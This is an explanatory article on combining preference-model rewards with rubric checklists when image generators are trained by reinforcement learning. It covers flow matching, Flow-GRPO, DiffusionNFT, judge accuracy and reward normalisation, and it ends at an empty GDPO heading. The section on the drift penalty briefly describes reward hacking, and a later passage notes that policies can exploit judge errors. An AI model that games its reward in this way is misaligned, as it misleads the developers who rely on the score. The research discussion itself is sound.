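# Combining preference rewards and rubric rewards in reinforcement learning for image generators

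## How an image generator learns from a reward

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images, then often improve its outputs with further training, called post-training. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the generator makes images, a separate program scores them, and the generator's weights are updated to make high-scoring images more likely. The score is called the reward. It commonly comes from either a preference model, which has learned from human votes, or a rubric, which is a checklist of questions about whether the image does what the prompt asked. Much recent work tries to use both at once, which is difficult partly because of how a single training step works.

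### From noise to an image

Most current generators are diffusion models or flow-matching models, which are close relatives. Flow matching is the simpler to describe. Training takes a real image x₀ and a sample of pure random noise x₁ of the same size, and blends them:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

Here t runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the blend, the value of t and the prompt, and predicts the velocity v = x₁ − x₀, the direction from the image towards the noise. Training minimises the squared error of that prediction. To make a new picture, a sampler starts from fresh noise at t = 1 and steps backwards along the predicted velocity until t = 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), an open model that appears often in this literature, takes 40 steps by default.

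That squared error doesn't measure whether a person would like the finished picture, or whether it contains the four giraffes requested. Post-training can add a reward that measures these things. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to SD3.5-M and raised its accuracy on GenEval, an automatic test of object counts, colours and positions, from 63% to 95%. In a separate run, accuracy at rendering requested text rose from 59% to 92%.

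### One training step

The generator under training is called the policy, and each image it makes in order to be scored is a rollout. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the generic loop. The sampler takes one prompt and draws several different starting noises, so that the policy produces several different images. These images form a group. A reward function scores each finished image, and the scores then become advantages:

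A = (r − mean) / std

where r is the image's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. Suppose four images for one prompt score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the last two images more likely and the first two less likely, with the strongest push at the extremes.

Images are compared within a group because prompts differ in difficulty. A score of 0.6 may be excellent for a crowded street scene and poor for a red apple. Older methods trained a second network to estimate the expected score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came to image generation from language models, uses the group's mean instead. Doubling every score in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, since the standard deviation doubles too. If all the images in a group score the same, their advantages are all zero and the prompt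 contributes nothing to the update.

Real groups are larger. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) generated 24 images for each of 48 prompts, or 1,152 images, per update of the weights. To save time, they generated these images at low resolution and in only 10 sampling steps. A full run lasted 150 updates, or about 173,000 scored images.

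### Two ways to turn an advantage into an update

Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO is a policy-gradient method. It raises or lowers the probability of what the policy did in proportion to the advantage, so that probability has to be computed, which takes a lot of computation with an ordinary flow-matching sampler. The sampler is also deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, which leaves the policy little room to try alternatives.

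The remedy is to add a little fresh noise at every step. A correction to the step's direction keeps the overall distribution of images the same as under the original sampler. Each step is now a draw from a bell curve whose centre depends on the predicted velocity, so its probability has a simple formula. Let ρ be the probability of a step under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the image. The update maximises

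min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

For an image with a positive advantage, the objective increases with ρ until ρ reaches 1 + ε. For an image with a negative advantage, it increases as ρ falls, until ρ reaches 1 − ε. The objective is flat beyond these limits, so a single batch is unlikely to move the policy far.

With very little added noise, the reward rose slowly. A moderate amount worked best, and with too much, the images degraded badly and training failed. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) points out that the method is also crude, because the score arrives only when the image is finished and every denoising step receives the same advantage, whether it set the layout or sharpened a small detail.

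DiffusionNFT does without these probabilities altogether. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, take the finished, scored images and treat them much as ordinary training data: they blend each one with fresh noise and let the network predict the velocity. From the current prediction v_θ and the prediction v_old of the policy that generated the image, they form a positive and a negative prediction:

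v⁺ = (1 − β)·v_old + β·v_θ

v⁻ = (1 + β)·v_old − β·v_θ

With β = 1, the value that Ban and colleagues use in their October paper, v⁺ is simply the current prediction, and v⁻ is its mirror image on the far side of the old one. Each image also carries a weight w between 0 and 1, and the loss is

L = w·‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − w)·‖v⁻ − v‖²

where v is the true velocity for that image and that noise. If w is close to 1, training pulls the current prediction towards the velocity that leads to this image. If w is close to 0, it pulls the mirror image there, which pushes the current prediction away.

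The weight comes from the advantage. In the version that Ban and colleagues use, it is

w = ½ + ½·clip(A/5, −1, 1)

An average image, with A = 0, gets 0.5. An advantage of 1 gives 0.6 and an advantage of −1 gives 0.4; only at 5 or beyond does the weight reach 1. (Their advantage subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so a group whose scores barely differ keeps small advantages.) These weights look timid, but a little algebra shows what they do. With β = 1, the prediction that minimises the loss for a single image and noise sample is

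v_old + (2w − 1)·(v − v_old)

An advantage of 1 sets the target one fifth of the way from the old prediction to this image's velocity. An advantage of −1 sets it the same distance in the opposite direction, and an advantage of 0 sets it at the old prediction. In practice the network has to compromise between many images and noise levels, but the advantage still acts as a signed step length.

The push away from bad images is essential. When Zheng and colleagues removed this negative term, rewards collapsed almost at once. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) draws the same contrast with rejection fine-tuning, which trains only on the good images. DiffusionNFT also works with any sampler and needs to store only the finished images, not the intermediate steps. In four tests with one reward each, it was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in wall-clock time.

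Flow-GRPO multiplies by A and DiffusionNFT weights by w, so both optimisers use exactly one number per image in the update. With either one, if a preference model gives an image a high score and a checklist gives it a low one, someone has to decide how to combine the two scores into one number before the update.

The obvious way to combine rewards is a weighted sum. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a June paper from largely the same team, uses r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, with a fixed weight for each reward and one group advantage computed from the total. Another option is to rescale each reward before adding. Whichever rule the designer picks, the optimiser cannot recover which reward an image did well on. The combination rule is therefore as much a part of the training objective as the rewards themselves.

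### The drift penalty and LoRA adapters

A model trained for long enough to maximize a score tends to raise it without improving what the score was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking. A common way to limit it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which increases as the model drifts from the starting model. In Flow-GRPO, the penalty grows with the squared difference between the velocities that the two models predict.

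Liu and colleagues trained with and without the penalty. Both versions reached 95% on the GenEval task, but an automatic image-quality score fell from 4.07 before training to 2.77 without the penalty, compared with 4.01 with it. When the reward was a preference model, removing the penalty did not lower image quality, but it reduced variety so much that different starting noises gave nearly identical pictures.

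The penalty slowed training in those experiments, and Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, argue that it limits optimisation and lowers performance. In the June experiments, Ban and colleagues set the penalty coefficient to 0.01 for SD3.5-M and to zero for FLUX.1-dev, a larger open generator. Without the penalty, the FLUX.1-dev runs depended even more on the design of the reward.

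These experiments also freeze the generator's original weights and train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead. For each selected weight matrix, the adapter has two thin matrices, B and A, whose product, times a constant, is added to the frozen weights. A rank-64 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 3% as many values to train as the full matrix. Everything a run learns is kept separate from the original weights, as a set of differences that researchers can store, compare or average with those of another run.

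### How the experiments measure improvement

The training reward is a poor measure of progress because the policy has been optimised to raise it. Both papers by Ban and colleagues evaluate mainly through paired comparisons, using the rubric from Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), a benchmark for models that judge images. The judge is a vision-language model, a network that processes both text and images. It receives the user's prompt and two images, compares them on criteria such as faithfulness to the prompt, text rendering and overall quality, and picks the better one.

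Judges of this kind can favour whichever image comes first, so each pair goes to the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time. In the October paper, an image that wins in both orders scores 1, one that loses in both scores 0, and a split scores ½. The win rate is the average of these scores over all prompts. If a model wins 500 of 1,000 prompts, loses 300 and splits 200, its win rate is 0.6.

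A win rate is how often the judge prefers a model's images to an opponent's. The opponent is usually the same generator before reinforcement learning, so 0.5 means no net change. The win rate gives little information about how strongly the judge prefers the images. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% intervals that Ban and colleagues reported in October extend about 0.025 to either side, so a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between two methods is weak evidence on its own.

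In the June paper, Ban and colleagues checked the judge directly against people. They collected 1,899 human votes on pairs of images from their combined-reward model and six alternatives, randomising the sides and hiding the judge's verdict. People favoured the combined-reward model in all six comparisons, as the judge had. This supports the judge's verdicts on which of two models is better, but gives much weaker support for the exact size of a win rate or the verdict on any single pair of images.

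The other yardstick is the Arena leaderboard, a public website where users enter their own prompts and vote between images from competing models without knowing which model made which. (Arena, the company behind it, employs several of the papers' authors.) The votes feed a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives every competitor a strength and finds the strengths that best explain who beat whom. The results appear as scores in the style of the Elo ratings used in chess. On the conventional Elo scale, the chance that model a beats model b is

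1 / (1 + 10^(−(sₐ − s_b)/400))

where sₐ and s_b are their scores. A lead of 50 points corresponds to winning about 57% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points to about 64%.

Arena scores come from real users with real requests, which no automatic judge can match. But they measure the gain from training less directly than a win rate against the untrained model does. A newly trained model competes against the whole pool of models, so its gain is the difference between two separately estimated scores, each with its own margin of error. In the leaderboard figures that Ban and colleagues report, the untrained FLUX.2-dev, one of the two generators in their October experiments, scores 1132.8, plus or minus 14 points.

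## Preference models and rubric checklists, and what each does alone

Generators trained on only one reward, either preference or rubric, usually got better at what that reward measured and often got worse at something else, partly because of how each score is made.

### What a preference score means

Each vote in a preference dataset records which of two images a person preferred for a given prompt. A preference model gives every image a score, and training fits these scores to the votes with the Bradley–Terry formula:

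P(image 1 beats image 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two images. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training minimises −log P for the image that won. This raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, most strongly for pairs that the model had ranked in the wrong order. On the Arena leaderboard's scale, a lead of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The leaderboard scores whole generators, whereas a preference model can score any image, including one that nobody has voted on.

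Only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 5 to every score leaves every predicted vote unchanged, so zero is not a threshold for acceptable quality, and an image that scores 10 is not twice as good as one that scores 5. The two images in a vote also share a prompt, so votes never directly compare a castle with a logo, and nothing in the votes would correct a model that scores all castles above all logos. Group advantages remove this problem by subtracting each prompt's mean score.

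A large lead in score means that most voters would agree on which image is better, even if the improvement is small. For example, nearly everyone might notice and prefer a slightly cleaner background. The score also doesn't record why people voted as they did. If a prompt requests four giraffes, a user might vote for a beautifully lit picture of three over a dull picture of four, and training would treat that vote exactly like a vote between two correct pictures.

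### PickScore, HPSv3 and the Arena reward model

PickScore is the oldest of the three preference models most relevant here. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app in which users wrote a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. The training set had about 584,000 of these judgements from 4,375 people.

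The model is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a pair of networks that convert a text and an image into two vectors of the same length. The score is the inner product of the two vectors, multiplied by a learned constant. A softmax turns the scores of two competing images into probabilities, which is equivalent to using the Bradley–Terry formula. For a tie, the target is one half for each image.

PickScore predicted 70.5% of held-out judgements, compared with 68.0% for human annotators and 56.8% for random guessing (ties earn partial credit). The annotators were friends and colleagues of the researchers and didn't know what the original user had in mind, so their result mostly shows how hard these votes are to predict. Kirstain and colleagues also found that PickScore often chose prettier images than the original CLIP did, though these were sometimes less faithful to the prompt. The CLIP design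 may contribute to this, because it compresses the whole prompt into one vector before comparing it with the image, which makes it hard to check details such as who is holding which object in which hand.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui et al., 2025) changed both the data and the network. Its dataset has 1.17 million comparisons and covers a wider range of quality, from the output of old generators to good photographs. For most of the dataset, 9 to 19 annotators judged each pair, with instructions that explicitly covered faithfulness to the prompt as well as aesthetics and overall coherence. HPSv3 replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model that processes the prompt and the image together, followed by a small network that produces the score.

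HPSv3 also outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each image instead of a single number. The predicted probability is then the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over both distributions:

P = ∬ sigmoid(r₁ − r₂) · N(r₁ | μ₁, σ₁) · N(r₂ | μ₂, σ₂) dr₁ dr₂

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and N is the bell curve. A wide spread pulls the probability towards one half, so the model can fit a noisy vote without forcing the two means apart. This refinement helped only a little: accuracy on the HPSv3 test set rose from 76.3% to 76.9%. The larger network mattered far more. A CLIP model trained on the same data reached 63.5%, and the original PickScore reached 65.6%.

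The Arena reward model, which Ban and colleagues trained for their October paper, starts from Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model with about four times as many parameters as the one in HPSv3. A single linear layer converts the network's internal state at the end of the input into a score. The training data are about 5 million votes on the output of more than 100 generators, cast on the Arena website between April 2025 and June 2026. The team removed careless voters and poor prompts, then trained the model for one pass over the remaining data. They also slightly varied the brightness, contrast and colour of the training images and added faint noise, so that the model would depend less on low-level pixel properties.

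The preference model worked better as a reward after training on more votes. Ban and colleagues saved versions of it partway through training and used each one as the preference reward in a separate run on FLUX.2-dev. The runs were otherwise identical, and all included checklist rewards. The table gives the resulting win rates.

| Votes used to train the reward model | Win rate over untrained FLUX.2-dev |
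|---|---|
| about 10,000 | 0.537 |
| about 100,000 | 0.607 |
| about 500,000 | 0.611 |
| full set, about 5 million | 0.642 |

The paper calls this a scaling law, but four points are weak evidence for one. The first tenfold increase brought a clear gain of 0.07. The next fivefold increase brought 0.004, which is indistinguishable from chance, and the last brought 0.031, about the size of the sampling error. Each point also comes from a single run. However, the learning rate was constant throughout, which removes one possible confound, so the early versions differ from the finished model mainly in how many votes they had processed.

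### How a prompt becomes a checklist

A rubric can be made without collecting votes. In the June paper, Ban and colleagues had a large language model, Gemini 3 Pro, break each prompt into questions that anyone could answer by looking at the image. Each question covers one visual detail, and together the questions must cover every detail in the prompt. The language model also lists which questions depend on which. These dependencies form a directed graph, where the parents of a question about a property or relation are the questions about whether the objects exist.

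The instructions include the example of a red cat sitting on a blue chair, which becomes five questions:

1. Is there a cat?
2. Is the cat red? (depends on 1)
3. Is there a chair?
4. Is the chair blue? (depends on 3)
5. Is the cat sitting on the chair? (depends on 1 and 3)

During training, a smaller vision-language model acts as the judge and answers the questions in order, parents first. If the answer to any parent is "no", the child scores 0 whatever the image shows. Otherwise the child scores 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" or "irrelevant". The faithfulness reward is the share of questions that score 1:

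faithfulness = (number of questions scoring 1) / (number of questions)

Suppose the policy draws a red cat on a blue sofa. Without the dependency rule, the judge might well answer "yes" to the question about the blue chair, because something blue is under the cat, and the image would score 3 out of 5. With the rule, the questions about the chair's colour and the sitting relation both fail because there is no chair, so the score is 2 out of 5.

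The graph also weights the questions without anyone having to choose the weights. An image with a cat of the wrong colour loses one point out of five, while an image with no cat loses three. A longer prompt in the October paper asks for a colouring-book mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. Its checklist has 16 questions, and an image with all these objects but no mandala would fail half of them.

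The October training set has 10,000 prompts and 182,230 faithfulness questions, an average of about 18 per prompt and a maximum of 70. Gemini 3 Pro writes all the questions in advance, so only the judge has to run during training.

### Questions about what should be absent

The instructions limit faithfulness questions to what the prompt mentions or implies. An image that includes every requested object can therefore score 1.0 even if it adds a crowd, a sunset and a vase of flowers. Ban and colleagues found that training could encourage such additions because they make the requested objects easier to recognise. Given a prompt for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, a policy trained on a preference reward and a faithfulness reward drew the steam but also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

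Their October recipe adds a constraint reward to discourage this. A language model classifies each prompt by how much freedom it leaves and records any required style or background. For a closed specification, it writes one question for each explicit prohibition, one about the background, one about the style, and always a general one about prominent unrequested additions. Looser prompts get questions only for the constraints they state, and prompts that invite embellishment get none. A "yes" always means the image complies, and the reward is again the share of "yes" answers. Training counts this reward only for closed specifications. The 10,000 prompts have 26,213 constraint questions in total.

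In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a logo for a YouTube channel called MaurzTV. The logo should be round, ultra-modern and sophisticated, with a space and science theme and no background. The table shows shortened versions of both checklists. The answers are for an imagined image of a sleek round badge with a rocket and an atom, the name misspelled "MaurTV", and a sky full of stars and planets behind it.

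| Checklist | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Is it a logo? | yes |
| Faithfulness | Is the text "MaurzTV" clearly visible? | no |
| Faithfulness | Is the logo round? | yes |
| Faithfulness | Does it have space-related elements? | yes |
| Faithfulness | Does it have science-related elements? | yes |
| Faithfulness | Is the design ultra-modern? | yes |
| Faithfulness | Does it look sophisticated? | yes |
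| Faithfulness | Is there no background? | no |
| Constraint | Does it show the exact text "MaurzTV"? | no |
| Constraint | Is the main design round? | yes |
| Constraint | Is the background plain, with nothing added? | no |
| Constraint | Is it in a logo style, without drifting towards photorealism? | yes |
| Constraint | Is it free of prominent unrequested objects and scenery? | no |

The faithfulness reward is 6/8, or 0.75, and the constraint reward is 2/5, or 0.4. A photograph of a television studio with "MaurzTV" on the wall could earn at most 0.25 for faithfulness. It would score 0 on whether it is a logo, and therefore also on the five questions about the logo's shape, theme and design.

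The channel's name, the round shape and the background appear in both checklists, so a misspelled name lowers both rewards. When a designer adds the two rewards together, these requests count twice.

### Flat rubrics

*RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a rubric without a graph. For each prompt, a language model, o4-mini, proposes criteria several times and then selects the ten most important. These cover image quality as well as object counts, colours, positions and written text. The same model marks each criterion 0 or 1, and the reward is the plain average. Because there are no dependencies between criteria, a missing object and a slightly wrong colour can lower the reward by the same 0.1.

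This simpler reward worked well in Feng and colleagues' own tests. They trained two autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece as a sequence of tokens. The larger one's GenEval score rose from 0.762 to 0.847, compared with 0.804 when it was trained on HPSv2, the predecessor of HPSv3. The simpler reward also raised its score on DPG-Bench, which uses longer prompts, from 81.3 to 86.1. But both benchmarks mostly check whether the requested content is present, as does most of the rubric, so they give little information about whether people would like the images more.

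In *AlphaGRPO*, Huang, Wu and colleagues use a similar list of questions but keep the judge's probability of answering "yes" as the score, so an answer with a probability of 0.95 earns more than one with 0.6. They also found that asking specific questions was more accurate than asking the judge to rate the whole image on a scale.

### How often the judge is right

A checklist reward is reliable only if the judge model answers the questions correctly. For the June paper, Ban and colleagues generated one image for each of 100 real user prompts and had a person answer all 1,810 questions about the images. Gemini 3 Flash matched the person's answers on 93.0% of the questions, and Qwen3.5-27B matched them on 91.9%. The team chose Qwen, an open model they could run on their own hardware, as the training judge. Sending all the questions in one call worked slightly better than sending them one at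 a time.

These percentages are less impressive than they seem, because 70% of the correct answers were "yes", and a judge that always answered "yes" would have scored about 70%. The share of failures a judge catches is more informative. The two stronger models caught between 81% and 85% of the details that the person had marked as wrong or missing, and missed roughly one in six.

A weaker judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, let half of them pass. Its overall accuracy was only about 5 points lower, but it answered "yes" about 11 points more often than the person did. On a prompt for an eight-armed Vishnu, it accepted many details about which hand held which object that the person had marked wrong. Such errors matter more in training than in evaluation. Fixing a detail that the judge already accepts earns the policy no extra reward, and if some kinds of failure pass more often than others, training will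 favour those.

Feng and colleagues saw a possible case of this. Their grader often miscounted objects in poor images, such as tangled bicycles or overlapping zebras. Their larger generator's counting score on GenEval rose from 0.456 to 0.613, but the score of the smaller one, which makes worse images, fell from 0.250 to 0.247. They attribute the drop to the grader, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller generator also got slightly worse at counting when they trained it on HPSv2, which doesn't involve the grader.

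The October experiments use a newer judge, Qwen3.6-27B, so the June accuracy figures don't apply to it directly. The questions may also contain errors. Ban and colleagues acknowledge that no human annotator has checked whether the faithfulness questions represent the prompts correctly.

### Training on a preference reward alone

The June paper has the clearest example of a preference reward going wrong. Ban and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on HPSv3 alone for 1,000 steps, which raised the HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered faithfulness, as measured by the checklist, by about 14%. Training FLUX.1-dev on PickScore alone for 1,250 steps lowered faithfulness by only 1.1%.

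Only the direction of the 33% change is informative, because a Bradley–Terry score has an arbitrary zero, which makes any percentage change in it arbitrary too. Faithfulness is a share of questions and has a true zero, so the 14% loss does measure size.

The win rates in the table are easier to compare. They show how often a Gemini judge preferred each trained generator to its untrained version. ImageReward is another Bradley–Terry model, trained on about 137,000 rankings by expert annotators.

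| Generator | Only reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | 0.522 |
| SD3.5-M | HPSv3 | 0.329 |
| SD3.5-M | ImageReward | 0.328 |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | 0.608 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3 | 0.507 |
| FLUX.2-dev | Arena reward model | 0.507 |
| FLUX.2-dev | PickScore | 0.461 |

PickScore clearly improved FLUX.1-dev, so a preference reward alone can improve a generator. But it barely changed SD3.5-M and made FLUX.2-dev slightly worse. HPSv3 was a worse reward than PickScore on both generators where the two can be compared, although it predicts human votes better and its annotators explicitly considered faithfulness. A preference model's accuracy on a fixed set of images is evidently a poor guide to how well it works as a reward over a thousand training steps.

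The FLUX.2-dev figures depend on the judge. In the October paper, Ban and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5.4, which gave 0.417 for the Arena reward model and 0.517 for PickScore, reversing their order. The intervals around these two figures are far apart, so sampling error doesn't explain the reversal. Both judges scored the best of five checkpoints from each run, which inflates the results a little. Neither reward produced a convincing gain under either judge.

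Ban and colleagues blame the use of a single score. Aesthetics and faithfulness both contribute to it, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. Suppose warmer light and richer texture add 0.5 to an image's score, and leaving out the fifth requested object subtracts 0.2. The score still rises by 0.3, so the image gets a higher advantage and the policy becomes more likely to generate it. Richer texture also suits almost any prompt, whereas putting the right object in the right hand is a different problem each time, so the policy probably learns to enrich texture much sooner.

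The changes during training fit this account. In both preference-only runs on FLUX.2-dev, the win rate on faithfulness was below one half and kept falling, while the reward kept rising. In the run with the Arena reward model, the win rate on aesthetics stayed at or above one half. In the example images, the policy added generic decoration and ignored parts of the prompt.

The votes themselves seem to contain only a weak signal about faithfulness, and people who vote between two images evidently forgive a good deal of missing detail. For the June paper, Ban and colleagues tested 11 commercial generators on Arena-T2I Hard, a benchmark they built from 310 especially demanding prompts with about 30 questions each. Recraft V4 came fourth in faithfulness but was 29th on the Arena leaderboard. HunyuanImage 3.0 came tenth of the 11 in faithfulness but was 15th on the leaderboard.

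Training on a preference reward does not always reduce faithfulness. On the same hard prompts, training on PickScore alone raised the share of "yes" answers from 0.328 to 0.353 for SD3.5-M and from 0.446 to 0.463 for FLUX.1-dev. HPSv3 lowered it to 0.281 for SD3.5-M but raised it to 0.468 for FLUX.1-dev, so the effect depends on the generator as well as the reward. The gains may occur because a generator that draws cleaner objects also passes more questions about them.

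### Training on faithfulness alone

Training on the checklist alone failed more consistently. On SD3.5-M, it raised faithfulness by 8% but did not improve PickScore or HPSv3. On FLUX.1-dev, it raised faithfulness by 6.8% but lowered PickScore by 2.5%, whereas a run that combined the two rewards raised both. On FLUX.2-dev, the checklist-only policy won 36.6% of its comparisons with the untrained generator (36.7% with GPT-5.4 as the judge). On a separate set of 791 public prompts from MMRB2, it won 33.6%.

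A faithfulness checklist doesn't reward the policy for drawing well. If the prompt asks for a red cat, the image gets the point once the judge can recognise one, and better fur or more natural light adds nothing to the reward. Two images in a group that contain the same requested things get the same advantage, even if one is beautiful and the other looks like clip art. So if an update damages texture or lighting, the checklist provides no signal for later updates to repair it.

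In the October paper's example images, the faithfulness-only policy washed out detail, as this would predict. It also dropped some of the requested style and scenery, which is harder to explain because the checklists include questions about style and setting. One reason may be that a single question out of 18 changes the reward by only about 0.06, so a policy can omit the requested style and still earn a higher reward if the plainer image makes two or three objects easier to recognise.

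### Which questions make a good reward

The failure of faithfulness alone could mean that checklists are unsuited to judging beauty, or just that nobody had included questions about it. The June paper has an experiment that bears on this. Ban and colleagues trained SD3.5-M for 1,000 steps with their default reward, which is PickScore plus the dependency-aware checklist, and compared it with four variants:

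- **No dependency rule.** The questions are the same, but the judge answers all of them and a failed parent no longer cancels its children.
- **Generic questions.** Every prompt gets the same 15 questions, such as whether the key objects are present and whether the background matches the prompt.
- **Aesthetic checklist.** A second set of questions, on matters such as lighting, composition and colour harmony, replaces PickScore.
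- **RubricRL-style rubric.** A flat list for each prompt mixes faithfulness and quality, again without PickScore. It averaged 15.5 questions per prompt.

The table gives the default's win rate against each variant.

| Variant | Default's win rate, overall | Default's win rate, faithfulness only |
|---|---|---|
| No dependency rule | 54.2% | 52.5% |
| Generic questions | 53.4% | 62.1% |
| Aesthetic checklist | 51.7% | 39.7% |
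| RubricRL-style rubric | 53.0% | 45.2% |

The default won all four overall comparisons, but by small margins. With 1,000 prompts, its 1.7-point lead over the aesthetic checklist is within sampling error, and only its 4.2-point lead over the version without the dependency rule is well outside it. Removing that rule hurt overall results the most, even though it changed none of the questions.

Two of the results reverse on faithfulness. Both variants without PickScore were more faithful than the default, and the aesthetic checklist won by about 60 to 40. This is probably partly because no preference model was pulling the policy away from the prompt. The aesthetic checklist's structure may also have helped. If the prompt asks for a cat, the question about how well the cat is drawn depends on the question about whether there is a cat, so an image without one loses quality points too. The generic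 questions did badly on faithfulness, presumably because they don't mention any particular object.

The faithfulness figures are rougher than the overall ones because the team extracted them by searching for keywords in the judge's written reasoning, and 30 to 40% of the judgements yielded no usable answer. The June paper also reports a win rate for aesthetics, but it comes from the judge's 1-to-6 score, which the judge's instructions define as an overall comparison. That probably explains why the aesthetics results almost exactly match the overall ones. It also means they aren't evidence that the default's advantage is specifically in aesthetics.

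A checklist can therefore cover aesthetics reasonably well if it includes questions about them. The variant with these questions came within 1.7 points of the default overall and was clearly more faithful, without using any human votes. Its main drawback was that it needed roughly ten times as much computation, because the judge had to answer a long list of extra questions about every image, whereas PickScore needs only a quick pass through a small network.

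## Reward scale and normalisation

A preference score can be any real number, while a faithfulness score lies between 0 and 1. A raw weighted sum of the two therefore depends heavily on their scales.

### The reward with the largest spread sets the ranking

Suppose the policy generates four images for one prompt, and both rewards have a weight of 1. The last three columns show the result of normalising both rewards before adding them.

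| Image | Preference | Faithfulness | Raw sum | Normalised preference | Normalised faithfulness | Normalised sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.63 | −1.21 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.82 | 1.21 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.82 | −0.73 | −1.54 |

The raw sum ranks image 1 first, although that image lacks half of the requested content. The ranking follows the preference score except for images 3 and 4, which have the same preference score and are separated by faithfulness.

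A typical difference in preference counts about six times as much as a typical difference in faithfulness, because the preference scores have a standard deviation of 1.22, against 0.21 for faithfulness. The average level of a reward has no effect, since the advantage subtracts the group's mean.

Per-reward normalisation subtracts each reward's mean and divides by its standard deviation before adding the rewards together, so both have a standard deviation of 1. Image 2, which is average on preference and good on faithfulness, now ranks first. Images 1 and 3, each very good on one reward and poor on the other, have almost equal totals.

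Within this one group, normalising has the same effect as giving faithfulness a weight of about 6 in the raw sum. Any weight between 5 and 10 would have put image 2 first. Some designers set such weights by hand. *PSR*, a method for placing several given subjects in one picture, combines rewards for the subjects' likeness, the match to the prompt, and aesthetics. The aesthetic reward is the HPSv3 score divided by 10. It was still often larger than the other two, so the developers gave it a weight of 0.2 and the others 0.4 each.

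A hand-set weight is the same for every prompt, but the spread of each reward varies by prompt. If every image generated for "a red apple" contains a red apple, the faithfulness scores have no spread, whereas the scores for a crowded street scene may vary widely. Normalising the rewards within each prompt's group of images in effect recalculates the weights for that group.

The preference reward can have the smaller spread. *CAST* (2026) compared PickScore with GenEval 2, a structured test of correctness, on images from four generators. PickScore values clustered near the top of their range, while GenEval 2 scores varied widely. In a raw sum of the two, the GenEval 2 score could easily dominate.

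The remedy also has several origins. *DanceGRPO* (2025), an early method for training image and video generators with GRPO, already normalised each reward separately before adding them together. *MO-GRPO* (2025) showed that GRPO's advantage is biased towards rewards with high variance, and rescaled the rewards to correct this. Its tests covered simple bandit problems, machine translation and instruction following. Ban and colleagues adopted the version called GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which NVIDIA researchers developed for language models.

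### Different results with the same advantage

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with summing rewards before normalising them. Its example is the smallest possible case, with two rollouts and two rewards that are each either 0 or 1.

Suppose the first of two rollouts earns neither reward and the second earns one. Their totals are 0 and 1, which group normalisation turns into advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second rollout earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1. The version used in the table above would give −1 and 1.) A rollout that meets both requirements is therefore reinforced no more strongly than one that meets only one. The paper calls this reward collapse.

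Normalising the rewards separately before adding them distinguishes a pair of rollouts with totals of 0 and 1 from a pair with totals of 0 and 2. In the first case, the rollouts tie on one reward, which contributes nothing, and the other reward gives −0.71 and 0.71. In the second case, both rewards give −0.71 and 0.71, which add up to −1.41 and 1.41.

The collapse in this example comes from dividing by the group's own standard deviation, so doubling every score leaves the advantages unchanged. A different divisor would also prevent it. *CANDOR* (2026) points out that Flow-GRPO's implementation subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. With that divisor, totals of 0 and 2 produce twice the advantage of 0 and 1, even if the rewards are summed without being normalised first. This form of collapse is therefore less of a risk for image generators trained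 with that code than for language models trained with standard GRPO.

A raw sum also discards information about how much each reward contributed to a rollout's total. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains image-captioning models, proves that two different sets of rewards with the same weighted sum give a rollout the same advantage. Normalising the rewards before summing them separates many of these cases. But within a group, the normalised sum is still a weighted sum with different weights, so other sets of rewards will tie.

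In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and the raw sum gives no signal. GDPO gives no signal here either, although the paper says its advantages would be non-zero. The normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58, −1.15 and −0.58, −0.58, 1.15, which cancel exactly. Two equally weighted rewards always cancel after normalisation when every rollout has the same total.

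For image generators, reward scale matters more than exact ties. A preference score can take any value, so two images with different qualities will rarely have the same total reward.

### The GDPO algorithm

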